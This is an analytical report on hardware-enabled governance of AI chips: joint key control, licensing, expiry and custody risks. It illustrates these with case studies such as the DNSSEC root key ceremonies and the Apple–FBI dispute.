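The main reason to require unanimity is to stop a coalition from writing rules against one state. A coalition could, for instance, slow down a type of chip or model used mostly in one country, over a political dispute or to force that country to share its technology. Any major state would therefore bargain for enough votes to block new rules, so its approval would be needed in practice anyway. Smaller states could share a seat as a bloc.

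When approval must be unanimous, the approver least worried about AI decides how strict the rules are. Adding approvers makes this problem worse, because the least worried member of a larger group will usually be even less worried. It also makes negotiations longer.

Updates expire because an owner could otherwise ignore stricter rules indefinitely. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the earliest updates might last only a month, so that engineers could quickly fix mistakes. Even with expiry, a state could wait for its rivals to install a stricter update and keep using the old one until it expired. For up to three months, it alone could do what the new rules forbid.

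### Three approvers

Suppose the United States, China and the European Union must all sign any change to the rules, but any two can extend the current ones. If China proposes a lower cap on the size of training runs and the United States refuses to sign, the old cap stays, even if the EU supports the change. China and the EU can then extend the current rules while talks continue. Without that option, the American refusal would also lock every chip in the system when the rules expired, and the United States could demand major concessions in return for its signature.

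Two approvers acting together have much more power than one. If China and the EU refuse to sign either new rules or an extension, every chip locks at the end of the current lifetime. Aarne and Petrie warn that two approvers could use this threat to make demands of the third.

Carrying out the threat would lock the two states' own chips as well, which weakens it. But a state would suffer less if it had a large stock of older, unrestricted chips or had found a way around the locks. The two may also be able to spare themselves, because an extension is a file they could sign, load onto their own chips and keep from the third state. This would work only while the file stayed secret. The scheme as described doesn't tie an extension to particular chips, so a single leaked copy would unlock the third state's chips too.

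Changing the number of signatures an extension needs makes one danger smaller and another larger.

| Signatures needed to extend | Refusals that can lock every chip | States that could secretly keep old rules alive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 3 | Any one |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | Any two together |
| 3 of 3 | 1 | Only all three together |

Aarne and Petrie also consider accepting the veto. Some people may think AI development should go ahead only with every major power's consent, and the power to lock chips could help a worried state win stronger safety rules or a fairer share of the benefits. The veto would be easier to accept if only research chips locked, while the chips that hospitals and banks rely on kept running.

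### The secret extension

If one signature is enough to extend the rules, no group smaller than the full set of approvers can gain leverage by refusing to sign, but any approver can keep old rules in force after agreeing to replace them. Suppose version 7 of the rules expires on 31 March. After new evidence of danger, all three approvers sign a stricter version 8, and their data centres begin installing it. One state then secretly signs an extension of version 7 until 30 June and loads it onto the chips in one of its data centres. Those chips keep running under the old rules because they have no record of version 8.

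Aarne and Petrie offer three remedies, which states could combine. The simplest is to require more signatures for an extension, but with three approvers the next step is to require two signatures, which brings back the hostage problem.

The approvers could also use attestation, in which each chip reports its firmware version to the other states. Rollback protection would stop a chip that had installed version 8 from returning to version 7. The cheating state could claim that chips that never reported were lost in transit, when it had moved them to a secret data centre. Its rivals would then need inspectors or spies to find out.

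The most ambitious remedy would keep each state's private key inside a guarantee processor, which would number or date everything it signed. The processor would not sign both version 8 and an extension that overlapped with it. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research. The remedy fails if the state has another copy of its key. Careful key holders keep backups, so the backups would also have to be inside processors that shared one record of what they had signed.

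### Rules that survive expiry, and rules that only loosen

Locking chips when a negotiation fails is a severe penalty. Some versions of flexHEG would soften it with a *baseline ruleset*, a simple and fairly restrictive set of rules that a chip falls back on when its current rules or licence expire. Aarne and Petrie compare this ruleset to a bill of rights, because no later decision could take away the uses it allows.

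Petrie and colleagues describe two kinds of computing that a baseline might allow. One is any work on a small cluster with a slow connection to the outside, since a determined criminal could get that much computing power anyway. The other is running particular programs that the authorities have signed as safe, such as a tested model with its safeguards in place. If the authorities signed common models, most chips that serve customers could run without a licence, and companies would need one mainly for research and development.

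A generous baseline would make the hostage problem less serious, because two approvers who refused an extension would stop the third state's frontier research but not its ordinary services. That would still be a large loss for a leading AI power, and Aarne and Petrie expect major states to find it unacceptable if it could last indefinitely.

The baseline has to be right from the start. A baseline that could be changed remotely would protect nobody, but without remote changes any loophole is permanent unless owners agree to a repair. An early approval could also turn out to be a mistake, because people may discover how to misuse a model long after the authorities have signed it as safe.

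A *ratchet* protects owners in another way, by allowing the rules to loosen but never tighten. The easiest way to build one is to have no expiry. Owners then install an update only if it lets them do something new, and nobody can force a new restriction on them. But nobody can make them fix a security flaw or respond to evidence that AI is more dangerous than people thought.

A ratchet therefore makes sense only if the first rules are very strict. Aarne and Petrie imagine that after a major AI incident, governments are convinced to ban all large computations on new chips except those on an approved list, and then add to the list. They point out that this is less extreme than it sounds, because almost all the world's existing chips would be unrestricted when the scheme began. For the same reason, the scheme would take years to have much effect.

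### A licence from any one state

Unlike the rules discussed so far, which apply to every chip, a licence can single out one owner. Aarne and Petrie propose limiting that power with a 1-of-n rule, under which any one of several major states can license a chip, so it can be stopped only if all of them refuse.

Letting any one of the signing states license a chip would protect a company or country that had fallen out with Washington, because it could ask Beijing or Brussels for a licence instead. It would also defeat most export controls. A chip smuggled from the United States to China would run on a Chinese licence, and the United States could not stop it. The arrangement suits dangers that all the signing states fear, such as a terrorist group with a stolen cluster, assuming none of them would license it.

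A licence from a single state can work alongside rules that require unanimous approval. For example, a Chinese licence would let a chip run but would not exempt it from a cap on training that all the approvers had signed.

Lost chips are harder to deal with when any one of several states can license them alone. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a government that reports some of its chips missing could rebuild trust by proving that nobody has licensed them since. That proof has to cover only one key if a single authority signs licences, but if any one of five states can sign alone, the other states would want proof from all five, especially from the state that reported the loss.

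### Checking without enforcing

Aarne and Petrie also describe an alternative without an off-switch. In a verification-only agreement, states would use guarantee processors to prove that they were following agreed rules, but the processors would not stop anyone from breaking them. If a state cheated or refused to provide proof, the other states would retaliate, probably starting by abandoning the rules too.

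This removes most of the powers that make joint control dangerous. Nobody signs licences or can lock a chip, and an owner can decline to answer an unlawful request for information. Updates don't have to expire either. Petrie and Aarne note in the technical part of the same series that a signed report shows which rules it was checked against, so owners can update when they choose.

Aarne and Petrie think an agreement that only verifies compliance would probably be more stable than one that enforces it, because if one state broke the rules, its rivals could drop them too as soon as they found out. If the chips enforced the rules, a state that had secretly learned to bypass the locks could ignore the rules while its rivals' chips were still restricted, and it could refuse to sign a fix.

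They support this with a simple model of two rival powers. Each gets a value of 1 if both keep the agreement. If one breaks it, a race begins, which ends in catastrophe with probability *p*. Otherwise, the side that broke the agreement wins with probability *q*. Winning is worth *W*, while losing and catastrophe are both worth 0. Keeping the agreement is the better choice when

*W* × (1 − *p*) × *q* < 1.

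Aarne and Petrie take *W* = 1.5 and *p* = 0.1 as reasonable values. The left side is then 1.35*q*, so cheating pays only if *q*, the chance of winning, is at least 74%. They expect *q* to stay near 50% under verification, so the agreement holds. If a secret way around enforced rules raised *q* to 90%, cheating would pay unless *p*, the risk of catastrophe, was above about 26%.

The result depends heavily on how much states want to win. If winning is worth 2, the threshold for *q* falls from 74% to 56%. The result also depends on treating defeat as no better than catastrophe, which Aarne and Petrie admit is unrealistic. If losing were worth 0.5, the original threshold would fall to 61%. Aarne and Petrie also wrongly conclude that cheating is never worthwhile if *p* is above 1/*W*. The inequality gives 1 − 1/*W*, so for *W* = 3 the risk of catastrophe must be above 67%, not 33%.

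The strongest argument for enforcement is that retaliation would come too late if a few hours of cheating could bring a decisive advantage. Under a verification-only agreement, states keep large numbers of unrestricted chips, which they could use for forbidden work the day the agreement collapsed. Aarne and Petrie wrote in April 2025 that such a quick advantage did not seem particularly plausible, but a government that disagreed would have good reason to prefer enforced rules.

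Petrie and colleagues describe a middle course, binding commitments, in which an owner puts its own chips under a rule for a fixed period and can't remove the rule early. Two rivals could each commit for a year and renew six months before the end, without either holding a key to the other's chips. If one failed to renew, the other would have six months' warning before the commitment expired.

### One international licensing body

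Governments could give the keys to a single institution instead of several states. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance: Building the Pause Button* proposes that a central authority, which could be a national regulator or a treaty body, set limits on computation and issue licences that expire. The authority could approve renewals automatically in normal times and deny them if a chip moved to a forbidden country or came under the control of a banned group. In an emergency, it could stop renewing licences altogether. A governance body, either international or made up of trusted states, would certify the hardware and authorise firmware updates.

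Like a national authority, an international licensing body would be able to act quickly and would have clear responsibility. But the states would have to agree on an institution that could switch off their AI industries, and flexHEG's designers assumed that they could not agree even on an inspector.

The Pause Button proposal is partly modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA inspects nuclear sites and reports what it finds, but can't turn off a reactor. A body that held the licence key would have far more power than the IAEA. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) also proposes an institution similar to the IAEA. Regional authorities, under bodies such as the African Union or ASEAN, would check compliance so that rich countries did not control the whole process. Under this proposal, a chip that missed its check-in would lose some capabilities rather than shut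 down immediately.

Aarne and Petrie's plan also includes an international body, but this one would set the hardware standard, oversee the factories and keep a register of AI chips and data centres. The approvers would keep the keys. This division seems easier for rival states to agree to, because the body's staff, if corrupt or captured, could falsify records but could not sign anything a chip would accept.

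### Speed against protection from abuse

A single authority with short licences could stop a dangerous training run within days or hours. Under Aarne and Petrie's scheme, every approver would first have to accept that the danger was real, including any whose own companies were doing the training. Even after they all agreed, an owner who objected could keep running its chips under the old rules until those expired, which could take up to three months, a long time in AI development.

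The same delay protects everyone from a government that invents an emergency to hurt a competitor. Whether delay or abuse is the greater risk depends on the purpose of the rules. Waiting for a unanimous decision is acceptable for a lasting cap on training runs, but not for stopping a model that has begun to cause harm.

States could keep some of the protection of joint approval and still respond faster in an emergency if they agreed on emergency powers in advance. Petrie and Aarne's design already allows fewer signatures for changing a number within a set range. Three approvers could unanimously adopt rules that let any two of them halve the cap on training runs for one month. The two could not ban AI work outright or name a particular company. They could still misuse the power, since a lower cap would hurt whichever country is ahead the most. The cut would take effect quickly only if the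 rules already expired every few days, so the approvers would have to shorten the rules' lifetimes before the emergency began.

### What exists so far

The part that checks joint signatures is easy to build. Petrie and Aarne set it out in about 20 lines of code. The enclosure, the guarantee processor and software that can judge an AI computation are much harder to build.

The August 2024 memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* forecast "compelling prototypes" by the end of 2025 if a concentrated research effort went ahead. A longer report from the same month, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), mentions work on a proof of concept made from ordinary components for less than $5,000 a unit. The builders did not intend this proof of concept to meet all the security requirements.

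In *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware Based Verification*, an essay for the think tank IFP, Nora Ammann and Dalrymple ask for about $30 million over three years to develop a mature prototype and argue that industry is unlikely to develop the technology alone. In April 2026 Gomes still described flexHEG as a proposal that depends on very few companies, essentially NVIDIA for design and TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, for production. Ansari concluded the same month that the mechanisms treaties need most are also the least mature.

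As of late 2026, no flexHEG chip is known to be on sale, and no state is known to have agreed to act as an approver. Petrie and Aarne wanted the system ready for large-scale use by 2027. They estimated that chips with the hardware built in would displace older ones in frontier AI work 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer starts. If NVIDIA started in December 2026, this would happen between mid-2030 and late 2034.

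## If the key holder is careless

A key holder can do great damage by accident. Staff may lose a key, let someone copy it, release a faulty update or leave a server down for a week. Petrie's 2025 paper lists three failures outside the chip, with countermeasures for each. The table adds the cost of each countermeasure.

| Failure | Effect | Petrie's countermeasures | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted keys | Chips stop permanently | Encrypted backups in several places, tamper-resistant signing devices, guarded buildings | More copies to steal |
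| Stolen keys | The thief can license any chip | Several parties must sign; different keys for different batches of chips | More parties must be available |
| Broken communication | Chips can't get new licences | Licences that last for days; satellite links or hand-carried storage | Suspension takes days |

Suppose each copy of a key has a 1% chance of being destroyed and a 1% chance of being stolen in a year. Keeping three copies in separate places cuts the chance of losing them all to one in a million, but raises the chance that a thief gets at least one to about 3%. Encrypting the backups reduces the risk from theft only if the thief doesn't also find the password.

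Using separate keys for ten batches has a similar drawback. The chance that a thief gets at least one key rises to nearly 10%, although each stolen key exposes only a tenth of the chips. Separate keys add no protection if all ten are kept in the same safe.

Petrie's list leaves out a rightful key holder who approves the wrong thing. That happened in two of the three cases below.

### Three failures at technology companies

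In February 2021 NVIDIA began selling the GeForce RTX 3060, a graphics card for games. To keep the cards available for gamers, it added a limit that roughly halved their speed at mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. NVIDIA said the limit relied on a secure handshake between the chip, its firmware and the driver, which is the software a computer uses to operate the card. In mid-March, less than three weeks after the card went on sale, NVIDIA posted a test driver for developers that removed the limit in some configurations. The company said it had included internal development code by mistake and withdrew the driver, but people had already copied it.

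NVIDIA's update process failed, and the company lost its ability to limit the cards as a result. Petrie (2024) mentions the mining limit and suggests that licensing would be simpler to build, because the chip wouldn't have to recognise what kind of work it was doing. That is probably right, but licensing wouldn't have prevented this mistake, because licensing firmware would also go through the maker's release process, and one bad release could remove the licence check.

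Withdrawing a flawed release doesn't stop owners from using it. Petrie points out that they could exploit it indefinitely by avoiding later updates. The maker can release a repair that raises the rollback counter, but an owner who wants to exploit the flaw won't install it. If updates expired, as Aarne and Petrie propose for jointly governed chips, owners could exploit the flaw only until that version expired, perhaps after three months.

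In the second case, a group called Lapsus$ broke into NVIDIA's network in February 2022, then stole and leaked two of the company's code-signing certificates with their private keys. The certificates had expired in 2014 and 2018, but Windows still accepted drivers signed with them because it makes exceptions for old drivers. Within days, researchers found malware signed with them. One of the group's demands was that NVIDIA remove the mining limit.

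Control over updates also failed, because outsiders could sign Windows software as NVIDIA. Recovery was weak too, because the stolen keys still worked after their certificates had expired. These certificates were for Windows software, and there is no public report that the thieves got the key that signs GPU firmware. But the case shows that an expiry date protects a device only if the device enforces it. The licences in Petrie's 2024 design contain no date, so a chip would accept a thief's licences until someone changed the public key in its firmware.

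The third case involved CrowdStrike, an American company whose security software monitors computers for attacks. On 19 July 2024 it sent Windows machines a new file describing what to look for. The file required 21 inputs but the software supplied only 20, and Windows crashed when the software tried to read the missing one. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million computers had crashed, less than 1% of all Windows machines.

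An update had, in effect, accidentally suspended millions of computers. Recovery was slow because many machines crashed before they could receive the correction, so technicians had to delete the file by hand. CrowdStrike said that about 99% of its customers' Windows machines were back online by 29 July, ten days after the failure.

Requiring more signatures would have helped only if one of the signers had tested the file separately. Releasing it gradually would have helped more. If CrowdStrike had sent it to 1% of those machines first and waited, the file would have crashed about 85,000.

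The same kind of error would have different effects under each of the three arrangements. If there is no off-switch and updates need the owner's signature, a careful owner can test an update on a few chips and reject it if it is faulty. A national authority could quickly force a faulty update onto every chip by issuing only licences that require the newest firmware. Joint control gives each approver a chance to find the fault before signing, but if they all miss it, every owner must install the faulty version or let their chips lock at expiry.

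A careless regulator could also issue a faulty licence. In the 2024 design, each new licence must have a higher ID than the last, so if a software error gave one licence the highest possible ID, the chip would run on that licence and then reject every later one.

### The odds if holders fail independently

Splitting a key among several holders can protect against both absent holders and theft. Suppose each holder is unavailable 5% of the time, each holder's share has a 1% chance of being stolen, and these failures are independent.

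| Signing rule | Chance that too few holders are available | Chance that a thief gets enough keys |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 5% | 1% |
| 1-of-5 | 1 in 3.2 million | 4.9% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.12% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 5-of-5 | 23% | 1 in 10 billion |

Under 3-of-5, signing fails when three, four or all five holders are away. The chance of that is

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.00116.

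Replacing 0.05 with 0.01 and 0.95 with 0.99 gives the chance of theft. Compared with a single holder, a 3-of-5 rule is about 43 times less likely to leave chips without a signer and about 1,000 times less likely to let a thief sign. A 1-of-5 rule is also less likely than a single holder to leave chips without a signer, but more likely to let a thief sign, and the reverse is true of a 5-of-5 rule.

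A national authority that works through the chip maker is less reliable than the "one holder" row suggests. The regulator has to sign each licence and the maker has to deliver it, so if each is independently unavailable 5% of the time, licences fail to arrive 9.75% of the time. If the regulator could send licences directly to the owner, this would fall to 5%.

Theft is also more likely, because in the 2024 design either the licence key or the firmware key is enough to unlock a chip. If each key has a 1% risk of being stolen, the risk of losing at least one is about 2%. If five regulators shared the licence key so that using it required three of them, the risk from that key would be close to zero, but the total would fall only to about 1% because the maker would still hold the firmware key alone.

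Under joint control with three approvers, new rules need all three signatures, and at least one approver would be missing about 14% of the time. Extending the current rules needs only two signatures, and fewer than two approvers would be available only 0.7% of the time. Carelessness would therefore delay rule changes fairly often but seldom stop chips. A thief would have a one-in-a-million chance of getting the three keys needed to write new rules, and about a 1 in 3,400 chance of getting the two needed to extend the current ones.

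A key holder's absence can't stop a chip that has no off-switch. There is still a 1% risk that the maker's firmware key is stolen, and the owner's signature protects against a stolen key only if the owner notices something wrong with the update.

All of these figures hold only if the holders fail independently. If there is also a 1% chance of an event that removes all five holders at once, such as a failure at a cloud company they share, the failure rate for 3-of-5 rises from 0.12% to about 1.1%. Most of the risk then comes from the shared event, and adding holders does little to reduce it. Political pressure can also affect several holders at once.

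### How the internet guards its root key

The key at the top of the internet's naming system is a good example of careful custody. The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names such as example.com into the numeric addresses computers use. An extension called DNSSEC adds signatures so that resolvers, the servers that look up names, can detect forged answers. Resolvers store one public key, whose private half, the root key signing key, signs a second key. The American company Verisign uses that second key to sign the root zone, the list at the top of the system.

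Until October 2016, ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet names, checked each request to change that list, the US Commerce Department approved it, and Verisign made the change. *Proposed Process Flow No. 6*, a 2008 diagram of one option for adding signatures, shows this division between an "Administrator" that authorises each change and a "Root Zone Maintainer" that edits, signs and distributes the list. When signing began in 2010, ICANN managed the root key on behalf of the Commerce Department, according to DNSSEC Deployment's *Root zone KSK practice statement issued* (2010).

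Commerce had the legal authority to decide, but resolvers didn't check for its approval. Verisign could have published a change that Commerce had never seen, and Commerce had no way to publish one itself. If officials had been slow to answer, new changes would have waited and the existing list would have stayed in use. A chip regulator that stopped answering would do much more harm, because chips need its signature to keep running.

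The 2008 diagram would have split the root key among two or more organisations. In the system that operators adopted, ICANN's affiliate PTI keeps the equipment and outsiders help to unlock it. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven officers to activate the key, none of them affiliated with PTI, ICANN or Verisign. (IANA is the name for the technical functions that PTI performs.)

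The equipment is in El Segundo, California, with a duplicate in Culpeper, Virginia. About four times a year, staff and officers meet at one of the sites for a ceremony, where they normally sign three months of Verisign's keys. Kim Davies (2020), then PTI's president, explains in *Root KSK Management in 2020* that they follow a published script while outside witnesses watch and a camera streams every step. Davies writes that the design is mainly meant to prevent undetected access, because the operators can replace a key if they know somebody has accessed it.

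In ten years of ceremonies, the staff had fixed every problem the same day. On 11 February 2020, the day before a ceremony, they were upgrading a lock when the safe would not open. The lock indicated that the combination was correct, but the bolt didn't move. A locksmith drilled for about 20 hours over two days, setting off the lock's anti-burglary mechanisms. *Drilling for the KSK* (APNIC, 2020), a participant's account, says people had expected the drilling to take a few hours.

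The ceremony took place on 15 February, and IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020) reported that the fault would not interrupt the service. The staff had been unable to sign keys for a few days, but the keys were for April to June, so they still had more than six weeks. They could also have held the ceremony in Virginia.

The pandemic was a harder test. In *Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony*, a message from the end of March 2020, Davies wrote that staff were not highly confident of reaching the normal quorum. Some officers had withdrawn for personal reasons or because of travel restrictions, and others could not get flights. If each of seven officers were instead unavailable independently 5% of the time, fewer than three would be available only about once in 166,000 attempts.

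ICANN's *Contingency Plans for Key Signing Key Ceremony* (2020) warned that if the ceremony were missed, signature checks would start to fail in July, causing widespread outages. The board approved four options in order of preference. The last was to stop signing the root and ask operators around the world to turn off their checks.

ICANN used the third option, a ceremony with local staff. Four of the seven officers sent their credentials to four surrogates in Los Angeles. They watched the ceremony on 23 April by video and could interrupt it. Everyone in the room worked for ICANN or PTI. The ceremony succeeded, but for that day the officers gave up physical control of the credentials that normally let them block misuse. Spreading roles around the world makes collusion harder, but Davies called it "basically your worst enemy" when recovering from a threat like the pandemic.

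### Changing the root key

Resolvers store the root's public key, so changing it is risky even when nobody has stolen the old one. ICANN planned the first change for 11 October 2017 but postponed it because of confusing signals about whether resolvers were ready. Verisign supported the delay, writing in CircleID's *A Closer Look at Postponing of Root Zone KSK Rollover Decision* (2017) that the change was not urgent. ICANN changed the key exactly a year late, and its *The Recent KSK Rollover* (2018) found that operators were well prepared.

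The second change took longer. The pandemic delayed preparations. ICANN also abandoned a key it had generated in 2023 because the hardware was reaching the end of its life, according to a timeline from NOG.FI, a group of Finnish network operators. ICANN generated another key in 2024 and published it in January 2025. By July 2026, ICANN reported that more than 95% of the resolvers that report their status had adopted the new key.

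ICANN switched to the new key on 11 October 2026. Four days later it announced that the change had gone as planned and that it was looking into reports of affected systems, according to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026). ICANN will revoke the old key on 11 January 2027. *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen*, in the German newsletter Domain Brief, found no major disruption but described an administrator whose older mail servers could no longer look up signed names and a router whose firmware contained only the old key.

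Operators had 21 months' notice of this planned change. If a regulator changed its licence key and 5% of a million chips missed the update, 50,000 would stop when their current licences ran out. An operator whose resolver fails can turn off signature checks until the problem is fixed, but a chip owner couldn't turn off the licence check. Replacing a stolen key would be harder, since there might be no time for notice.

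### How long chips can run without a signer

The root survived both problems in 2020 because staff sign keys well before anyone needs them. Chips could get similar protection by storing licences. If a chip always has *s* spare licences of length *L*, it can run for at least *s* × *L* after the signing server fails, and at most (*s* + 1) × *L*. A deliberate suspension could therefore also take up to (*s* + 1) × *L* to stop the chip.

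| Licence length | Spares | Every chip keeps running for | Last chip stops after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0 | No guaranteed time | 1 day |
| 7 days | 0 | No guaranteed time | 7 days |
| 7 days | 1 | 7 days | 14 days |
| 1 day | 13 | 13 days | 14 days |

With weekly licences and no spares, a one-day outage would stop about a seventh of the chips, assuming that expiry dates are spread evenly over the week. If each chip held one spare licence, none would stop during the first week of an outage, but a ten-day outage, about as long as the CrowdStrike recovery, would stop about 43% of them.

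The arrangements in the last two rows take equally long to suspend a chip, but the daily licences nearly double the outage that every chip can survive. A regulator should therefore prefer many short licences to a few long ones, as long as owners collect a new one each time they use one. The main drawback is the memory required. Petrie estimates that recording daily licences for five years would take about 2,000 permanent bits, probably far more than existing chips have to spare.

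Petrie suggests giving each chip enough licences that its owner doesn't have to apply often, but few enough that a regulator can still halt the chips in an emergency.

The DNS root system also uses overlapping signatures. Each quarter has nine slots of about ten days, and the signatures for neighbouring slots overlap by at least five days, according to CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023). A new signature can therefore arrive several days late without causing an outage.

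In April 2020 the staff signed nine months of keys in one session, in case they couldn't meet again that year. ICANN released the signed material to Verisign one quarter at a time, according to its *SKR 2020-Q4 Has been Transmitted to Verisign*.

A chip regulator could copy this by signing six months of weekly licences in advance, storing them away from the signing key and releasing two at a time. If the signing server were lost, chips could keep running for months, and the regulator could still suspend a chip within two weeks by withholding its next licence. Whoever stored the licences could issue them early, so the list of powers would need to include that person.

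This method would not work with Petrie's 2025 design, because nobody can sign those licences before the chip asks for them. A chip with this design also stops working immediately if it restarts while the signer is unavailable, however long its last licence was. If chips restart once a month on average, a three-day outage would stop about a tenth of them. A power cut that took down both a data centre and its connection could stop all the data centre's chips.

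### What would settle which arrangement tolerates error best

Whether licensing is worthwhile depends partly on how much computing lawful owners would lose to mistakes, compared with how much smugglers would lose to the off-switch. If five million chips needed licences, an error that stopped them all for one day would lose their owners five million chip-days. The estimated 140,000 chips that smugglers diverted to China in 2024 could do about 51 million chip-days of work in a year. If licensing stopped all the smuggled chips, about ten days of total outage a year would cancel the gain.

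That calculation gives a day of computing the same weight no matter who uses it. A government that feared how smuggled chips might be used would accept more outages, while a hospital that rents computing would accept fewer. Better measurements could replace the guesses of 5% and 1%, but they can't resolve that disagreement.

Two of the root key's first 41 ceremonies (about 5%) had problems that staff couldn't fix on the day, but neither interrupted the service. This is limited evidence, because the sample is small and a ceremony held four times a year is very different from a server that signs licences all day.

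A trial on a few thousand chips with willing owners would provide better evidence. The organisers could run one group with a single signer, one that needs signatures from three of five key holders, and one without licences, and record every chip that stopped by mistake. They should also switch off the signing servers for a week without warning, make the key holders restore a key from backup, and put a harmless fault in an update to see who notices it before release. To test whether the five holders fail independently, the organisers would need to record whether those holders failed at the same times and whether they shared a supplier.

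## If the key holder is ordered or threatened

Even a careful key holder may sign, or refuse to sign, under pressure. Who applies the pressure largely determines whether the holder can resist and whether anyone else finds out.

| Source of pressure | Example | What the holder can do | Who would know |
|---|---|---|---|
| The proper authority, acting lawfully | A court tells a chip maker to sign firmware that stops a terrorist group's chips | Obey, or contest the order in court | The public, unless the order is secret |
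| Another state | A country where the maker has offices demands licences for its own companies | Refuse, leave the country, or ask its own government for help | Possibly nobody, if that state's law forbids disclosure |
| An official of the same government, acting improperly | A minister tells the regulator to cut off a political opponent's chips | Ask for the order in writing, report it, or resign | The officials involved |
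| Someone who threatens staff | A gang threatens an administrator's family | Report it, if the administrator dares | Possibly nobody |

Most defences work against all four kinds of pressure, including the lawful kind. Apple held out for six weeks in 2016, and a company that can resist a corrupt minister for that long can resist a legitimate emergency order for just as long.

### Apple and the FBI

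On 2 December 2015 Syed Rizwan Farook and his wife killed 14 people and injured 22 in San Bernardino, California. The FBI recovered Farook's work iPhone and had a warrant to search it. The county health department, which employed Farook and owned the phone, also agreed to the search. But the FBI didn't have the passcode, and if Farook had turned on a certain setting, ten wrong guesses would make the data permanently unreadable. The latest backup the FBI could get was from 19 October, about six weeks before the attack.

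On 16 February 2016 a magistrate judge, Sheri Pym, ordered Apple to help. The US District Court for the Central District of California's *Order Compelling Apple, Inc. to Assist Agents in Search* (2016) required Apple to do three things:

- disable the automatic erasure;
- let the FBI enter passcodes electronically instead of by hand;
- remove the delays that the software added between guesses.

The order suggested that Apple supply a signed software file containing the phone's unique identifier, so that it would run only on that phone. The file would run from temporary memory and leave the phone's operating system and data unchanged. Apple could load the file at its own premises and give the FBI remote access, so the file would never have to leave the company. Apple had five business days to object.

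No statute specifically required phone makers to do this. The order relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets federal courts issue orders that are "necessary or appropriate" to their work and "agreeable to the usages and principles of law". In 1977 the Supreme Court had used the Act to make the New York Telephone Company help investigators record the numbers a suspect dialled. The Court considered how closely the company was connected to the case, how much the order burdened it, and whether its help was necessary.

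Prosecutors argued that all three factors favoured them. *Motion to Compel Apple Inc. to Comply* (Decker, Donahue and colleagues, 2016) said that Apple "retains the technical ability to comply". Apple had written the software that blocked the search, and it wrote and signed software as part of its normal business. Nobody else could help, because iPhones run only software that Apple has signed. Prosecutors also argued that only the direct cost of complying counted as a burden, not any damage to Apple's reputation.

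Apple refused, and its *A Message to Our Customers* (2016) called the software "something we consider too dangerous to create" and warned that the technique would work on any number of phones. On 25 February, Apple asked the court to cancel the order, arguing that Congress should decide whether the government could have such a power, according to the introduction reproduced in the blog post *READ FULL-TEXT Apple Inc Motion To Vacate* (2016). Other prosecutors were already waiting, including Manhattan's district attorney, who had 155 to 160 devices to open. Apple predicted that foreign governments would demand the same tool. According to MPR News' *Apple court filing calls iPhone order dangerous, unconstitutional* (2016), Apple also argued that code is speech, so forcing the company to write it would violate the First Amendment.

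Both sides were partly right about reuse. Apple's signature would have covered the phone's identifier, so nobody could have adapted the file for another phone without a new signature. But Apple could easily have made another file, and a court that had ordered one would have found it harder to refuse a second. Similarly, the device ID on a chip licence stops a thief from using the licence on a second chip, but a government could still demand a second licence.

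### The New York ruling and the withdrawal

On 29 February, a judge in New York reached the opposite conclusion in a drug case. The phone ran older software, which Apple already knew how to bypass. *In re Order Requiring Apple, Inc. to Assist* (Orenstein, 2016) notes that Apple had said it would unlock the phone if a court lawfully ordered it to, the same position it had taken in at least 70 earlier cases. Apple gave the investigators suitable wording for the order, and objected only after the judge invited it to comment before he ruled.

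Orenstein ruled that the All Writs Act does not let courts create a power that Congress has considered and not adopted. Even if it did, he would have denied the request on each of the three factors from 1977. According to a summary by Just Security, the burden on Apple included harm to its reputation, a kind of harm that the California prosecutors wanted to exclude.

The government appealed Orenstein's ruling on 7 March, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Order Requiring Apple Inc. to Assist*. The ruling did not bind the California court, which was due to hear Apple's objections on 22 March. On 21 March, the government asked for a delay because an "outside party" might be able to unlock the phone. On 28 March, it reported that it had the data and no longer needed Apple, according to the Clearinghouse's *In re Search of an Apple iPhone*. The next day, Pym (2016),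 in *Order Vacating February 16, 2016 Order*, cancelled the original order and denied both sides' motions as moot.

The order had stood for six weeks and Apple had signed nothing. No higher court decided whether the government could have forced it to.

Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024), in *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, expect chip companies to resist on-chip rules in a similar way. A chip maker would probably have its strongest case against an order to write new firmware, such as a version that disables chips it has already sold. That is close to what the FBI wanted from Apple. Its case would be weaker against an order to sign one more licence or remove one customer from an approved list. A licensing server does both routinely, so complying would be a tiny burden and require no new code.

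Resisting an order, as Apple did, protects only against forced signatures. If a regulator holds the licence key, the government can suspend a chip by not signing, and the maker can't restart it by objecting.

### Britain's secret notice to Apple

In January 2025 the British government gave Apple a secret order called a technical capability notice. The JURIST article *UK withdraws Apple data access mandate amidst pressure from US* cites section 253 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 as the legal basis for the order. Section 255(8) of the Act bars companies from disclosing such notices.

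The notice concerned Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature of Apple's iCloud that keeps encryption keys on customers' own devices, so Apple can't read the data even if a court orders it to. In February 2025, after newspapers reported the notice, Apple withdrew the feature from British users. The Record pointed out at the time that if the notice was the reason, Apple could not legally say so.

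In August 2025 a court filing showed that the demand covered iCloud customers anywhere in the world, according to Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple's appeal against Home Office backdoor*. That month Tulsi Gabbard, then US Director of National Intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. But the *Financial Times* reported on 1 October that Britain had issued a new order in September. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the court that handles such cases, dismissed Apple's first claim because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought a second in July 2026.

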